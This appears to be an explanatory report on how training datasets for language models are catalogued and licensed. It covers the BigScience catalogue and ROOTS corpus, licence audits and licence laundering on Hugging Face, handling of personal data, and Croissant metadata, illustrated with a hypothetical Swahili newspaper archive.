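The designers avoided existing metadata standards because they expected them to discourage volunteers who had never used one. For the same reason, they did not make volunteers place a source within a strict hierarchy of continent, country and region. This suited sources whose readers span continents, such as an Arabic news site read from Morocco to Iraq. "Middle East and North Africa" describes such a site better than "Africa" and "Asia" would.

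The team had made representativeness across places a central aim, but their design made it hard to measure because volunteers could tag locations at different levels of detail. One volunteer might have tagged a source "Tanzania", another "Eastern Africa", and a third "Africa" and "Kenya". Many entries named no country, so the team could not report systematically on countries. To produce totals for large regions, they used only the first tag in each entry and, where a country appeared without a region, assigned it to one by hand. For the four languages they studied by region, they grouped all the tags by hand.

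They did not test whether stricter fields would have discouraged volunteers, but some would have required very little effort. A volunteer could have chosen "Tanzania" from a menu without knowing any standard, and software could have added the code and the region automatically. This would not have helped with a source that covers twenty countries, but it would have removed much of the manual work.

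Volunteers found other parts of the form harder than the place tags. In the survey, they said they had trouble finding suitable sources and details of custodians, licences and amounts of data. More than a third of the entries had no licence information. Volunteers also asked for a way to upload spreadsheets and for a search that tolerated spelling differences, to check whether a source was already in the catalogue.

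For future catalogues, McMillan-Major and colleagues recommend choosing a machine-readable standard after all, such as DataCite, a basic schema that many data repositories use. Most of the BigScience fields could be converted to it. However, DataCite requires a year of publication, which the BigScience form doesn't record, and a newspaper that is still being published has no single year. They suggest recording a range of dates instead. A developer could then search for the Mwanza archive's dates, 1985–2009.

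They also recommend working with libraries and archives, whose staff already describe collections as part of their jobs. The Mwanza librarian could probably give the number of issues and the terms of use in minutes, while a volunteer in another country might spend an hour guessing. However, an institution may describe each item in detail but say much less about the collection as a body of data.

Their other main suggestion is to divide the work. One volunteer could propose a source, another could look up its licence, and someone with more experience could review the result. Students might do this as an exercise in courses on language data. Smaller tasks would make it easier to join, but somebody would still have to manage the unfinished entries. The team admitted that its own system for checking entries was underdeveloped.

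### From the catalogue to ROOTS and BLOOM

Volunteers kept adding entries after the hackathons, and the catalogue reached 252 entries. BigScience then used it to help build ROOTS, a training corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The project used this corpus to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns from its data.

According to Laurençon and colleagues, 62% of ROOTS by size came from sources that participants selected and documented, and 38% came from OSCAR, a multilingual dataset extracted from Common Crawl. They wrote that the project used OSCAR because the documented sources fell about a third short of the text it wanted for its computing budget, and because a model trained without a web crawl would have been hard to compare with earlier models, which had relied heavily on them. Native speakers helped set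 the filters that removed spam and machine-generated pages from OSCAR.

The catalogue's share of ROOTS was well below 62%, because the documented part also includes program code (about 11% of the corpus), Arabic datasets from another catalogue, and websites that participants suggested separately. Subtracting the code leaves about 51%. Laurençon and colleagues do not say how much of that 51% came from the 252 entries.

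The documented part of ROOTS also contained crawled text. One of the catalogued datasets, WuDao, was a web-based corpus that supplied much of the Chinese text. For websites, the team retrieved copies from Common Crawl instead of visiting the pages. They started with 614 web domains, taken from the home pages in the catalogue and the separate suggestions. They obtained text from 539 of them and kept 147 datasets after cleaning, which made up about 39 gigabytes, or 2.4% of ROOTS. A person had chosen each of these sites, unlike those in OSCAR, but the owners may not have been asked for permission.

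This route would not have worked for the Mwanza archive. The team extracted text only from ordinary web pages and discarded PDFs, so someone would have had to write to the library, obtain permission and process the files separately. The published list of sources for ROOTS is mostly ready-made datasets, Wikimedia sites and other collections that are easy to download. Primary sources made up half of the catalogue, but many would have needed similar work before they could be used to train a model.

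The table below compares the number of catalogue entries at the end of the hackathons with the amount of text in ROOTS. An entry with several languages counts once for each group. The last column includes text from OSCAR and other sources outside the catalogue.

| Target group | Primary sources | Processed datasets | Organisations | Gigabytes in ROOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29 | 13 | 18 | 485.0 |
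| Chinese | 9 | 4 | 7 | 261.8 |
| French | 13 | 4 | 11 | 208.2 |
| Spanish | 17 | 2 | 17 | 175.1 |
| Programming languages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 174.7 |
| Portuguese | 7 | 3 | 9 | 79.3 |
| Arabic | 13 | 3 | 9 | 74.9 |
| Indic languages | 8 | 11 | 7 | 71.3 |
| Vietnamese | 8 | 15 | 6 | 43.7 |
| Indonesian | 15 | 8 | 5 | 20.0 |
| Catalan | 1 | 14 | 6 | 17.8 |
| Basque | 15 | 0 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Niger-Congo languages | 11 | 5 | 13 | 0.4 |

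Niger-Congo languages appeared in 15% of the entries but supplied only about 0.03% of the text. The team took 13 languages from OSCAR, none of them Niger-Congo, so all the Niger-Congo text had to come from the documented sources. Swahili had 236 megabytes of text, including 109 from five websites. English had about two thousand times as much as Swahili. The invented archive's 9 million words, at six or seven bytes each, would have increased the Swahili text by roughly a quarter. Finding and clearing one more newspaper can therefore matter a great deal for a language with so little text, though it would hardly change the total for English.

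The records remained useful after collection. Each document in ROOTS kept enough metadata to trace it to its source, and the team published a description of each component. They also reported that a software bug had restricted the GitHub code to files under the GPL family of licences, an error outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a later program for searching the corpus and commenting on its sources. It also notes that BigScience applied only part of its data governance plan, which included explicit agreements with custodians.

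Laurençon and colleagues showed that a large project can use records to choose much of its data. They did not train a comparable model without the documented sources, so their work does not show whether choosing data this way made BLOOM more accurate or less harmful.

### Catalogues with a narrower scope

In 2021, four BigScience participants used almost the opposite method to build Masader, the other catalogue that supplied Arabic datasets to ROOTS. Alyafeai, Masoud and colleagues searched repositories and the research literature and found about 299 candidates (*Masader*, 2021). They kept 200, requiring each dataset to come with a publication, date from after 2010 and suit work such as language modelling. The four researchers, all fluent in Arabic, read the paper and download page for each dataset and filled in 25 fields. They noted missing facts and marked any conflict between the page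 and the paper for later checking.

Masader also used a closed list of 29 dialect labels: Modern Standard Arabic, classical Arabic, four regions, 22 countries and "other". This made it possible to count resources by dialect, which the BigScience team could not do. Egyptian was the most common dialect, followed by Algerian, Moroccan and Saudi, while the Somali, Djiboutian and Mauritanian dialects had only three resources each. Masader could not include a newspaper archive that no researcher had written about, so it was better at describing known data than at finding new sources.

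Masader has since opened to outside contributors. It had more than 500 datasets by August 2022, when Altaher, Fadel and colleagues presented a new interface in *Masader Plus*. According to the project page, ARBML's *Masader*, it now has more than 600 datasets and over 40 contributors. The page's sample record is for Shami, a collection of 117,805 sentences in Levantine Arabic, and lists the Jordanian, Palestinian, Syrian and Lebanese parts separately with their sizes. Three of the parts have only a country name as their dialect label, but the Palestinian part has the code "ar-PS" and a longer description, so a search for codes would miss the other three.

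The Southern African Centre for Digital Language Resources (SADiLaR), a public institution, also runs a regional catalogue and was still adding to it in 2026. Its *Resource Catalogue* lists corpora from March and May of that year in isiNdebele and Afrikaans, in which specialists at North-West University had labelled each word's part of speech. ROOTS contains no isiNdebele. Most of the resources received funding from South Africa's Department of Arts and Culture, and users can download them from the same site at a permanent address. SADiLaR thus avoids two of the BigScience catalogue's difficulties, finding volunteers and obtaining the data after describing it. But the collection consists mainly of resources that specialists were paid to make, so scanned newspapers would probably not appear in it until a funded project had turned them into a corpus.

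## Can the entries on custodians, licences and personal data be relied on?

Four fields in a catalogue record concern other people's rights: the custodian, the availability of the data, the licence and the presence of personal data. A volunteer can identify a newspaper's language from one page, but these four fields can be harder to fill in because the answer may depend on an unpublished contract or on one sentence in thousands of articles.

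| Field | Decision it serves | Who can know the answer | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Whom to ask for permission or removal | The organisation itself, and often anyone who reads its website | The contact publishes the data but does not control the rights |
| Availability | Whether and how to obtain the data | Anyone who tries the link; only the custodian knows whether access will last | The link stops working, or users mistake access for permission |
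| Licence | Which uses are allowed | The rights-holders of every source in the dataset | An uploader guesses, or grants rights that belong to someone else |
| Personal data | Whether to collect the data and what to remove | Only someone who has examined the contents | A volunteer guesses or leaves the field blank |

### Custodians and the BigScience governance scheme

BigScience needed to know who the custodians were because it planned to make agreements with them. Jernite and colleagues, writing for the project's data governance group, proposed a scheme with six roles. One organisation could hold several roles.

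- Rights-holders have a legal claim on the data. They include authors, publishers and people whose private details appear in it.
- Providers bring data into the scheme. A provider may be the rights-holder or an intermediary, such as an archive.
- Hosts store the data, control access to it and deal with requests to remove material.
- Modellers train models and ask hosts for the data they need.
- A data stewardship organisation brings the others together and supplies shared tools and standard agreements.
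- Helpers, such as lawyers and advocacy groups, advise on the law and speak for people whom the technology affects.

Suppose the library in Mwanza, with the publisher's consent, provides its scans of *Gazeti la Ziwa* to a university in Dar es Salaam, which hosts them. In its agreement with the university, the library could limit use to non-commercial research and ask for a copy of the cleaned text in return. The university would then sign an agreement with each modeller. That agreement would have to repeat the library's conditions, add any of the university's own, and forbid the modeller to pass on copies. Jernite and colleagues call this passing on of restrictions "contractual flow-down".

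Suppose a woman discovers a letter about her illness that she wrote to the newspaper in 1994, and asks the university to remove it. If the request is legitimate, the university deletes the letter. Its agreement with the modeller may require the modeller to fetch a fresh version of the data after a fixed period, so the letter eventually disappears from the modeller's copy too. Deleting the letter would achieve little if anyone could download and share the archive, so the scheme restricts copying. Jernite and colleagues also want hosts to be close to providers, so that the woman and the university would be subject to the same law and more likely to agree on what counts as a legitimate request.

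The scheme has drawbacks. Researchers who repeat an experiment want exactly the same data, but two teams that fetch the archive a year apart may get different versions. Deleting the letter from the archive also does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. A host with forty providers may have to reconcile forty sets of terms, and some communities will want their own licence, as Māori groups have. Jernite and colleagues suggest offering a standard licence to providers without lawyers and classifying all other licences so that hosts can work out the combined restrictions. They found the legal agreements one of the hardest parts to develop.

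This scheme depends on finding someone who can sign the first agreement. Without a named contact, a modeller cannot ask for permission and the woman with the letter has nobody to complain to.

McMillan-Major and colleagues report that 24 of the 192 entries in the BigScience catalogue did not specify a custodian. Universities and research institutions were the most common type, with 45 entries, followed by companies (41), non-profit organisations (26), private individuals (20), government bodies (17) and libraries, museums or archives (16). Two custodians were communities and one was a startup. Private individuals may be the hardest to reach over time, because a person who changes jobs or dies often leaves no successor.

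Custodians are also unevenly spread across countries. Volunteers gave a custodian's location in 164 entries, most often Spain (27), the United States (22), Vietnam and Indonesia (14 each), India (11) and Colombia (10). Only 13 entries had a custodian in an African country, although 29 entries included Niger-Congo languages. At least 16 of those 29 therefore had a custodian outside Africa or none with a known location. A Kinyarwanda speaker who wanted something removed might have to write to an organisation on another continent, governed by laws she does not know. Jernite and colleagues had hoped to avoid this by using local hosts.

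These figures count every entry that had an answer, whether or not the answer was right. McMillan-Major and colleagues do not report whether anyone wrote to the contacts, or whether those who replied had the authority to give permission. Emailing a sample of fifty contacts would have largely settled both points.

### Availability is not permission

Volunteers recorded either a download link or a contact for requests. This is the easiest of the four fields to check, since anyone can try the link, but a dataset's availability can change at any time. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus was unavailable to outsiders for almost two years, until the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, recreated and shared it. Conversely, Jernite and colleagues note that after a maker removes personal details from a dataset, copies of the old version may circulate for years, so an entry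 marked "withdrawn" does not mean that nobody has the data.

A more serious mistake is to treat a working link as evidence of permission. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use, although the books' authors and publishers had granted no rights. A Danish rights organisation forced its withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court later held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A developer can therefore be liable for how it obtained data, even where the law permits the training.

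### What BigScience volunteers found about licences

BigScience volunteers first stated whether a source had explicit licence terms. If it did, they selected a general description, such as "research use", and could add a standard licence or paste the text. If the terms were missing or unclear, they gave their best assessment of whether developers could train on the data while respecting the wishes of the people involved, which is a difficult judgement for a volunteer without legal training.

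Of the 192 entries, 71 (37%) had no licence information. Another 56 had an open licence, 30 were under copyright, 18 were for non-commercial use, 18 were in the public domain and 10 were for research use. Seven had multiple licences and two had terms that forbade distribution. An entry could be counted in more than one category.

The figure of 71 entries with a blank licence probably overstates how often volunteers failed to fill it in, because the 30 entries for organisations had no licence questions. If all 30 are among the 71, volunteers left the licence blank in 41 of the other 162 entries, or about a quarter.

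Even then, a blank may mean that the volunteer failed to find the licence or that the source never had one. Legal specialists and researchers disagree about how to treat data without a licence. Jewitt and colleagues point out that the rights-holder keeps full copyright by default. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, argue that makers who attach no licence have set no conditions, so developers can often treat the dataset as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. The stricter reading seems safer for a newspaper archive or a set of novels, where somebody clearly owns the text. The looser one is more plausible when the makers added little of their own and the underlying text is free to use.

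McMillan-Major and colleagues admit that the catalogue accepted and displayed processed datasets that breached the terms of their sources, which may have helped people find them. They suggest that future catalogues show such an entry only to the person who submitted it until someone resolves the problem. This would keep the dataset out of search results but also hide the breach from developers who already had a copy. A catalogue could instead keep the entry visible, mark the breach clearly and remove the download link.

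Someone would still have to find the entries where a volunteer wrongly stated that the terms matched. McMillan-Major and colleagues think this requires a governance body like the one Jernite and colleagues proposed.

### An audit of 1,858 datasets

Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, checked licence labels on a much larger scale, auditing 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, further training that teaches a general model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks. The journal version of the audit is Longpre, Mahari and Chen's *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

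For each dataset, annotators collected every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code (a site that links research papers to code and data) and in the paper itself. They then looked for a licence that the makers had given to the data, not just to the accompanying code. If there were several, they used the strictest. They recorded whether the licence allowed commercial use, required users to credit the makers, and required adaptations to keep the same terms (a share-alike clause).

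The table below compares the labels on the three sites with the annotators' findings. The last column counts datasets that a site listed as open to commercial use even though their makers had limited them to non-commercial or academic use.

| Site | No licence stated | Licence stated | Stated category agreed with the audit | Wrongly listed as commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 349 (67%) | 58 |
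| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 260 (46%) | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 478 (86%) | 7 |

The annotators reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 31%. Most of the missing licences therefore existed, often in the paper or on the makers' page, but nobody had copied them to the site where developers look.

By their own counts, Mahari and colleagues' headline error rate of over 50% holds only for Hugging Face, where 54% of the stated labels were in the wrong category. The rate was 33% on GitHub and 14% on Papers with Code. They also report that the sites labelled data too permissively in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases respectively. Those figures appear to include datasets with restrictive licences for which the site had no label, which is inconvenient for a careful developer but less misleading than a wrong label.

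Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face labelled as permitting commercial use, the annotators confirmed the label for 176 (38%), found non-commercial or academic terms for 122, and found no licence from the makers for 164. Restrictive labels were much more reliable. Of the 107 datasets that Hugging Face listed as non-commercial or academic, the annotators found such restrictions in 93 (87%). Commercial developers can therefore reasonably exclude datasets based on this field, but a permissive label alone is not enough evidence that a dataset can be used commercially.

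Mahari and colleagues attribute many of the errors to contributors who mistook the licence on a GitHub repository's code for a licence on its data. The mistake is easy to make because a repository usually has one licence file, and its authors may not have considered the data separately. Software licences such as MIT and Apache are mostly permissive, which would explain why the incorrect entries tend to be more permissive than the correct ones.

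Some of the audit's judgements are disputable. Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded, and may not bind a third party who never agreed to them. The sample covers popular fine-tuning datasets, whose makers usually published a paper, so the audit provides little evidence about obscure datasets or the huge web crawls that developers use for a model's initial training.

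A company that obeys every licence restriction has less varied data to work with. Datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task and drew on 4.2 text sources, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 for those that allow commercial use. If the company also avoids unlabelled datasets, it loses some that it could lawfully have used.

To make checking easier, the group released a searchable tool that lets developers filter the datasets by licence and generate a "data provenance card" for the ones they select. The card lists each dataset's sources, creators and licence, so developers who train on many datasets don't have to write a summary of each. According to MIT News, the researchers planned to extend the work to speech and video, and to study how the terms of source websites carry over into datasets.

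### An open label on a restricted source

The audit established which licence a dataset's makers had chosen, but not whether they had the right to choose it, which matters whenever a dataset contains other people's work.

In the Mombasa example, the radio station allows the calls to be used only for non-commercial research, and the university publishes the transcripts on those terms. A second team combines the transcripts with two other Swahili sources and turns them into 50,000 questions and answers. The team uploads these to Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, the licence it had used for its code.

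| Dataset | Licence or terms | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the Mombasa calls | Non-commercial research only | Forbidden |
| Encyclopaedia articles | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Allowed, but adaptations must keep the same licence |
| Old government notices | Public domain | Allowed |
| Combined questions and answers | Apache 2.0, according to the uploaders | Allowed according to the label |

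A company searching for commercially usable Swahili data finds the combined dataset at once. An annotator who followed the audit's method would probably approve it too, because its makers uploaded the licence label themselves and clearly meant it to cover the data. Somebody would have to identify the three sources, find the university's page and read its terms to discover the problem. The Apache 2.0 label also conflicts with the encyclopaedia articles' share-alike clause, which requires a different licence.

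The company's options now depend on how well the second team kept its records. If each question is tagged with its source, the company can delete the ones that came from the calls, or write to the station for permission. If the questions aren't tagged, the company has to abandon the whole dataset or accept the risk. A volunteer prompted by the BigScience form would still have had to find the university's terms.

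Companies and researchers have begun to automate this tracing. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025) describes NEXUS, a system built by LG that uses AI to trace a dataset back to its sources and assess the terms at each step. Kim, Sohn and colleagues analysed 17,429 entities and 8,072 sets of licence terms. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences appeared to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still did once the system had also assessed the terms of their sources.

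Kim and colleagues argue that human experts cannot trace dependencies on this scale, and report that their system was more accurate and cheaper than lawyers at the tasks they tested. But the 605 datasets passed one company's assessment, not a court's. According to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, the system combines scores on 18 criteria using a proprietary formula. Lawyers also check the findings, but the company does not guarantee that they are correct. Even if half of the 2,247 rejections were mistaken, about two in five of all the datasets assessed would still fail.

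### From datasets to models and applications

Licence information is also lost after training. Jewitt and colleagues examined 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to a GitHub application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model had one in 88.8% of cases. They call this "license laundering", because a developer who checks only the last licence cannot tell that an earlier one was missing.

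One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 of the applications used. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but nine of the 21 training datasets listed on its page have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

Jewitt and colleagues checked whether the original licence terms survived in the 87,639 chains where every item had a licence. Permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike terms did so in only 4.7% (739 of 15,678), and every other type of restriction did so in less than 7%. The makers of the image dataset wukong100m prohibited commercial use, but none of the 89 models trained on it had a similar restriction.

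A changed label does not prove that anyone broke a licence. A share-alike clause applies to adaptations, and counting labels cannot settle the legal question of whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured labels, not legal status. The figures are stronger evidence that a custodian who attaches a condition to a dataset cannot expect later users to hear of it. Jernite and colleagues proposed flow-down agreements to prevent this by making each recipient contractually responsible for informing the next.

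Much of the problem comes from a few old, popular datasets. The most influential tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked. One of these popular datasets, BookCorpus, reached 1,695 applications. Correcting a few dozen records could therefore inform many developers. An accurate entry for BookCorpus, though, would have to report the books' conflicting copyright notices, which no single label could do.

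Tracing is also limited because training data is declared in a form that software can read for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and Jewitt and colleagues could study only those. Correct licence entries for every dataset would not help a developer find out what the other models were trained on.

Even a dataset with the correct licence label may lack the licence text and any copyright notices, which permissive licences generally require anyone who redistributes the material to include. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 74.2% of the GitHub applications examined had both, compared with only 3.2% of the models and 2.3% of the datasets on Hugging Face. This may be because GitHub users customarily add a licence file, whereas the design of Hugging Face lets uploaders select a licence from a list and add nothing else. Users who see only the licence's name may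 not know whom to credit.

### Personal data in the BigScience catalogue

The first version of the BigScience form had a detailed section on personal data. McMillan-Major and colleagues wanted this information so that engineers could protect privacy when processing a source, and so that people could later have their details removed. They based three categories on US health privacy law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

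- General: names, postal and email addresses, account names, dates of birth or death, recognisable photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints or a voice.
- Numeric: telephone numbers, vehicle and device identifiers, IP addresses, medical record numbers and other unique numbers.
- Sensitive: ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic or health information, and details of a person's sex life or sexual orientation.

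Volunteers estimated how likely a source was to contain each category, on a scale from "very likely" to "none", and then selected the particular kinds of information. The instructions told them to assume that personal data was present unless they had a good reason to think otherwise. Anyone who answered "none" had to give a reason. The form's ready-made reasons were that the material was fictional or that it was general knowledge not written by or about private individuals.

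Volunteers reported personal data in 84 entries (44%) and only the names of authors in another 18 (9%). They marked 25 entries (13%) as having no personal data. The answer was unclear or missing in about a third of the entries.

McMillan-Major and colleagues concluded that volunteers could not estimate this accurately, so they dropped the question. The project instead assumed that every source contained personal data, which engineers would look for when they processed the text.

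As with licences, some answers may be blank because the form did not ask these questions about organisations. Thirty entries had no answer, and the catalogue contained thirty organisations. If these are the same entries, the volunteers were not at fault for nearly half of the apparent gap. Many of the remaining answers would still be unclear, and nobody had verified the others.

There is good reason to doubt even the 25 entries marked as having no personal data. Volunteers could select "fictional" as the reason a source had none, and one who glanced at a description of BookCorpus could easily have done so. But many of the novels in BookCorpus included the author's personal email address. The team's assumption was sensible, because wrongly assuming that a source has no personal data can expose someone's address or illness, while the opposite mistake adds some processing time.

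However, the new rule lost useful information. It treats a site with journalists' names above its articles the same as a forum where patients discuss their treatment, because both contain personal data. The catalogue therefore would not help a developer decide which sources to avoid. The team could have kept one narrower question about whether a source regularly contains health, political or religious details about private individuals. A volunteer could often answer that from the subject of the site, without estimating how many telephone numbers it contained.

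### Automatic scanning

McMillan-Major and colleagues suggest that future projects scan sources automatically when volunteers submit them. Software can examine far more text than a volunteer can, and it is good at finding things with a regular form, such as email addresses and telephone numbers. A scan could replace a guess of "somewhat likely" with an approximate count.

Names are harder to detect, and software finds some people's names less reliably than others'. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite research on datasets from US institutions in which detection was worst for the names of Black Americans and of Asian and Pacific Islander people. If a developer relied on such software to remove names, these people would be more likely to remain identifiable. A scan could also undercount the names in a source where such names were common, so that the source appeared safer than a similar one whose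 names the software recognised.

These results come from US data, and the error rate for a Tanzanian newspaper might be higher or lower. A developer has to know the text's language and region to choose suitable software or test it properly. McMillan-Major and colleagues therefore want accurate entries on language varieties and locations, partly to protect privacy. A tag such as "Africa" would be little help in choosing a program to find Sukuma names in Swahili text.

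Removing names does not always make people anonymous. Jernite and colleagues point out that most longer texts are unique, so someone can often find the author of a tweet by searching for its words. A letter in *Gazeti la Ziwa* about the only midwife in a named village would identify her to local readers without using her name, but software that looks for names and numbers would miss it.

Deciding what to do with the results also takes judgement. Depending on local law and the purpose of the data, a host might delete a name, disguise it, or keep it and restrict access. A newspaper archive with every politician's name removed would be of little use to historians, but the host might have to remove the names of children in court reports.

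Finally, scanning requires access to the text, and the Mwanza archive has no direct download. The practical solution would be to send the librarian a scanning program and ask for the totals, or to request a few hundred pages as a sample. Either would require a working contact at the library and somebody there with time to help.

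## How is dataset metadata made readable by software, and can AI fill it in?

Software can filter thousands of dataset records in a second if every record gives the same fact under the same name and in the same form. Differences that a person would overlook can make a program fail. Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, has a field named "dataCollectionTimeframe" for the period when the makers collected the data. According to MIT-LCP, the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology, the format's own programming library writes this name with a capital F in "Frame". A program searching for the official spelling would miss records that use the library's version.

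Inconsistent values cause similar problems. In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) list the licence of an example image dataset, PASS, as "cc-by-4.0". The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), from MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the format, gives the licence's web address for the same dataset. Both entries refer to the same licence, but a simple filter would treat them as different.

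### How Croissant works

Croissant extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. Schema.org already had standard names for a dataset's title, creator and licence, so Croissant's designers kept these and added what machine learning needs. A Croissant record is a text file of names and values, in a format known as JSON-LD. It accompanies the data files, which stay as they are. Akhtar and colleagues divide a record into four layers:

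- The description layer covers the dataset as a whole, including its name, version and licence.
- The resource layer lists the files and their formats. One entry can cover a whole set, such as every JPEG image in a compressed folder.
- The structure layer shows how the contents form records, like the rows and columns of a table. For PASS, it joins each image to the row about that image in a separate file.
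- The semantic layer gives the contents a meaning. It can identify a number as a latitude, a column as the labels, or a group of records as the ones for testing a model.

Datasheets and data cards consist mainly of prose, which Akhtar and colleagues consider hard for machines to process. The Responsible AI fields bring many of the same questions into Croissant. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 of them:

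- Collection and preparation (6 fields): how and when the makers collected the data, the type of method, the original sources, any missing data, and the cleaning steps.
- Labelling (6): how people labelled the data, on which platform, who they were, how many labels each item has, how the makers dealt with disagreements, and which software helped.
- Compliance (4): personal and sensitive information, plans for maintenance, methods of filling in missing values, and other changes to the data.
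- Safety and fairness (4): intended uses, limitations, biases and social impact.

These fields have fixed names, but 19 of the 20 accept any text as a value. The field for the type of collection method comes with recommended answers, such as "Surveys" and "Web Scraping". Yet in one of MLCommons' own examples, a set of satellite images of burnt land, that field contains the number of images and their size in pixels. Software can detect whether the field for biases contains text, but it can't reliably sort datasets by that text.

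*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 fields in Croissant version 1.1, released in January 2026. Twenty are Responsible AI fields and ten are core fields: name, description, web page, licence, creator, publisher, publication date, language, citation, and whether the makers are still updating the data.

### The newspaper archive as a Croissant record

Suppose that the library in Mwanza later gets the publisher's permission to share the text of *Gazeti la Ziwa* with registered researchers. It puts the text in a table with one row for each article. A short Croissant record might look like this, with words in capitals standing for web addresses and other long values:

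```json
{
  "@context": "STANDARD DEFINITIONS",
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "conformsTo": "CROISSANT VERSION 1.1",
  "name": "Gazeti la Ziwa archive",
  "description": "Weekly newspaper from Mwanza, mostly local news and letters",
  "url": "ARCHIVE PAGE",
  "creator": {"@type": "Organization", "name": "Gazeti la Ziwa"},
  "publisher": {
    "@type": "Organization",
    "name": "University library, Mwanza",
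    "email": "LIBRARIAN'S ADDRESS"
  },
  "datePublished": "2026-03-02",
  "temporalCoverage": "1985/2009",
  "inLanguage": "sw-TZ",
  "license": "LIBRARY'S TERMS OF USE",
  "rai:personalSensitiveInformation": "Names, addresses, health, politics",
  "distribution": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:FileObject",
      "@id": "articles.csv",
      "contentUrl": "DOWNLOAD AFTER LOGIN",
      "encodingFormat": "text/csv",
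      "sha256": "CHECKSUM"
    }
  ],
  "recordSet": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
      "@id": "articles",
      "field": [
        {
          "@type": "cr:Field",
          "@id": "articles/date",
          "dataType": "sc:Date",
          "source": {
            "fileObject": {"@id": "articles.csv"},
            "extract": {"column": "date"}
          }
        },
        {
          "@type": "cr:Field",
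          "@id": "articles/text",
          "dataType": "sc:Text",
          "source": {
            "fileObject": {"@id": "articles.csv"},
            "extract": {"column": "text"}
          }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

| Lines | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @context, @type, conformsTo | Where software can look up the names; that this is a dataset; which version of Croissant the record follows |
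| name, description, url | The title, a summary for human readers, and the archive's web page |
| creator, publisher | The newspaper that produced the articles, and the library that shares them, with a contact address |
| datePublished | The day the library released the table |
| temporalCoverage | The years in which the newspaper appeared |
| inLanguage | Swahili as used in Tanzania |
| license | The page with the library's terms |
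| rai:personalSensitiveInformation | A Responsible AI field, in free text |
| distribution | One file, with its address, its format (a plain table) and a checksum |
| recordSet | Each record is an article with two fields, a date and a text; the "source" lines give the file and column for each |

Unlike the BigScience form, the record has a dedicated field for the years 1985–2009. This field comes from schema.org, whose other dataset properties can also be used in Croissant.

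The rules on language and custodians are looser. Apart from a few technical lines, version 1.1 requires a name, description, web page, licence, creator, publication date and files. It only recommends a publisher and a language, and a contact address is optional. The library could therefore publish a valid record that did not mention Swahili or include a contact address.

### What software can do with a record, and what it cannot check

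If the library embeds the record in its web page, search engines can index it. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* that this works wherever the dataset is published. Google's Dataset Search has a filter for datasets with Croissant records, so a small library's archive can appear beside collections from the large platforms.

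The record also makes the data easier to load. Akhtar and colleagues show that a few lines of code can load Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, into common machine-learning tools. A researcher with access to the Mwanza table wouldn't have to write a program to work out which column held the text.

The checksum is a code calculated from the contents of the file. Changing a single character changes the code, so two teams can compare codes to confirm they trained on identical articles. If the library removes a reader's letter about her illness, it has to publish a new checksum and should give the table a new version number.

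A program can filter datasets by licence if their records link to well-known licences. The Mwanza record links to the library's own terms, which a person would have to read. The library could add a structured statement of permitted uses. Version 1.1 supports codes from the Data Use Ontology, a vocabulary common in health research, and rules written in a language called ODRL. MLCommons (2026) expects AI agents to use such statements to check automatically whether a proposed use is allowed.

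However, software follows the codes even when they are wrong. The explanation of one example in the Croissant specification describes two conditions, general research use and non-commercial use, but the record contains the code for health or biomedical use instead of general research. A historian's program would reject this dataset even though its maker meant to open it to historians. A format check would not reveal the mistake because the record is correctly formatted.

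The same applies to licences. In the earlier example, a team put an Apache 2.0 label on Swahili questions taken partly from radio transcripts licensed for non-commercial use. That label would pass as a valid entry. Croissant 1.1 can record which datasets a new one derives from, so a program could compare their licences, but only if the team lists the transcripts as a source.

### Adoption and the NeurIPS rules

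Three large dataset platforms, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, support Croissant. Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant records on these platforms in 2024, and MLCommons put the total at 700,000 in February 2026. Platforms generate most of this metadata from the data files. According to Arda and colleagues, this automatic metadata covers only the structure of the data, so the total is a poor measure of how many datasets have useful documentation.

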